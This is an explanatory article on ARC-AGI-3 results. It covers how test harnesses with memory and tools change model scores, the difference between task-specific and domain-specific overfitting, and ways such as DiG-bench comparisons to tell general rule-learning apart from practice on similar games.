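The Standard harness still measures how well a model decides what to write down for later. GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% with it, depending on its reasoning setting. With the Provider Adapter, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9%, even with reasoning set to "none". Most of the points it lost in the Standard harness therefore reflect trouble carrying knowledge from one move to the next, not an inability to work out the games. A company that wants to know how an agent will cope with unfamiliar work should test it with the memory and tools it will have for that work. Comparisons with people need more care. In another harness, Astra could run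 code, and it wrote programs to navigate, fight and predict patrols in a maze game with guards. The human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats that result as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

### Practice on similar games

Keeping the test games private prevents the simplest kind of leak, but it can't stop a developer from training a model on thousands of games of the same type. The foundation distinguishes two kinds of overfitting. Task-specific overfitting is preparation for particular games. The foundation released an extreme example, a program that scores 100% on the demonstration games by replaying human moves. Domain-specific overfitting is preparation for the format in general, for example by training on large numbers of similar computer-generated games.

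*ARC-AGI-3* presents evidence that the second kind affected the earlier grid puzzles, which represent colours by numbers. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor the colour code, yet the model's reasoning correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. Its training data must have included a good deal of ARC material. Practice of this kind can clearly help, though the test doesn't show how much it helped Gemini. A model with only 4 billion parameters won the 2025 competition on ARC-AGI-2, the second set of puzzles, with 24%, using generated puzzles and further training during the test. Faisal reports that by December 2026 the winning score was 91.25%.

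In Chollet's terms, practice on similar games increases a model's priors and makes the test easier to generalise to. The model then needs fewer actions, and its score rises as if it had become a more efficient learner. It would still have to discover each game's rules, but it would know which rules to try first. People bring experience too, since most have played video games, although the designers tried to avoid resemblance to existing ones.

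Results on other tests can help separate general learning from practice. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18% on ARC-AGI-3, and Opus 5, released later, scored 30.2%. Anthropic did not explain the jump. The Decoder considers targeted data and reinforcement learning plausible causes, and reports that independent tests suggest narrower gains. If part of the improvement was specific to the ARC format, we would expect smaller gains on other tests. But smaller gains are only weak evidence of this, because the same improvement in skill can raise scores on two tests by very different amounts, especially when one test's scoring squares efficiency and gives most weight to late levels.

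Outside the benchmark, OpenAI points to GPT-5.6 Sol beating a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's knowledge cut-off. But the game is a sequel, so the model's training data could have included a great deal about how to play its predecessor.

*DiG-bench* (2026), another test of discovering rules through play, uses two comparisons that would help here. The first is between runs where a model is given the rules and runs where it is not. A model that plays well only with the rules can carry out a plan but has trouble discovering the rules itself. The second is between five ARC-AGI-3 games and versions that express their logic in short strings of text instead of grids, although some of the spatial puzzles could not be translated exactly. A model whose advantage came only from practising on coloured grids should lose much of it in the text versions, while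 a model that had become better at working out unfamiliar rules should keep most of it.
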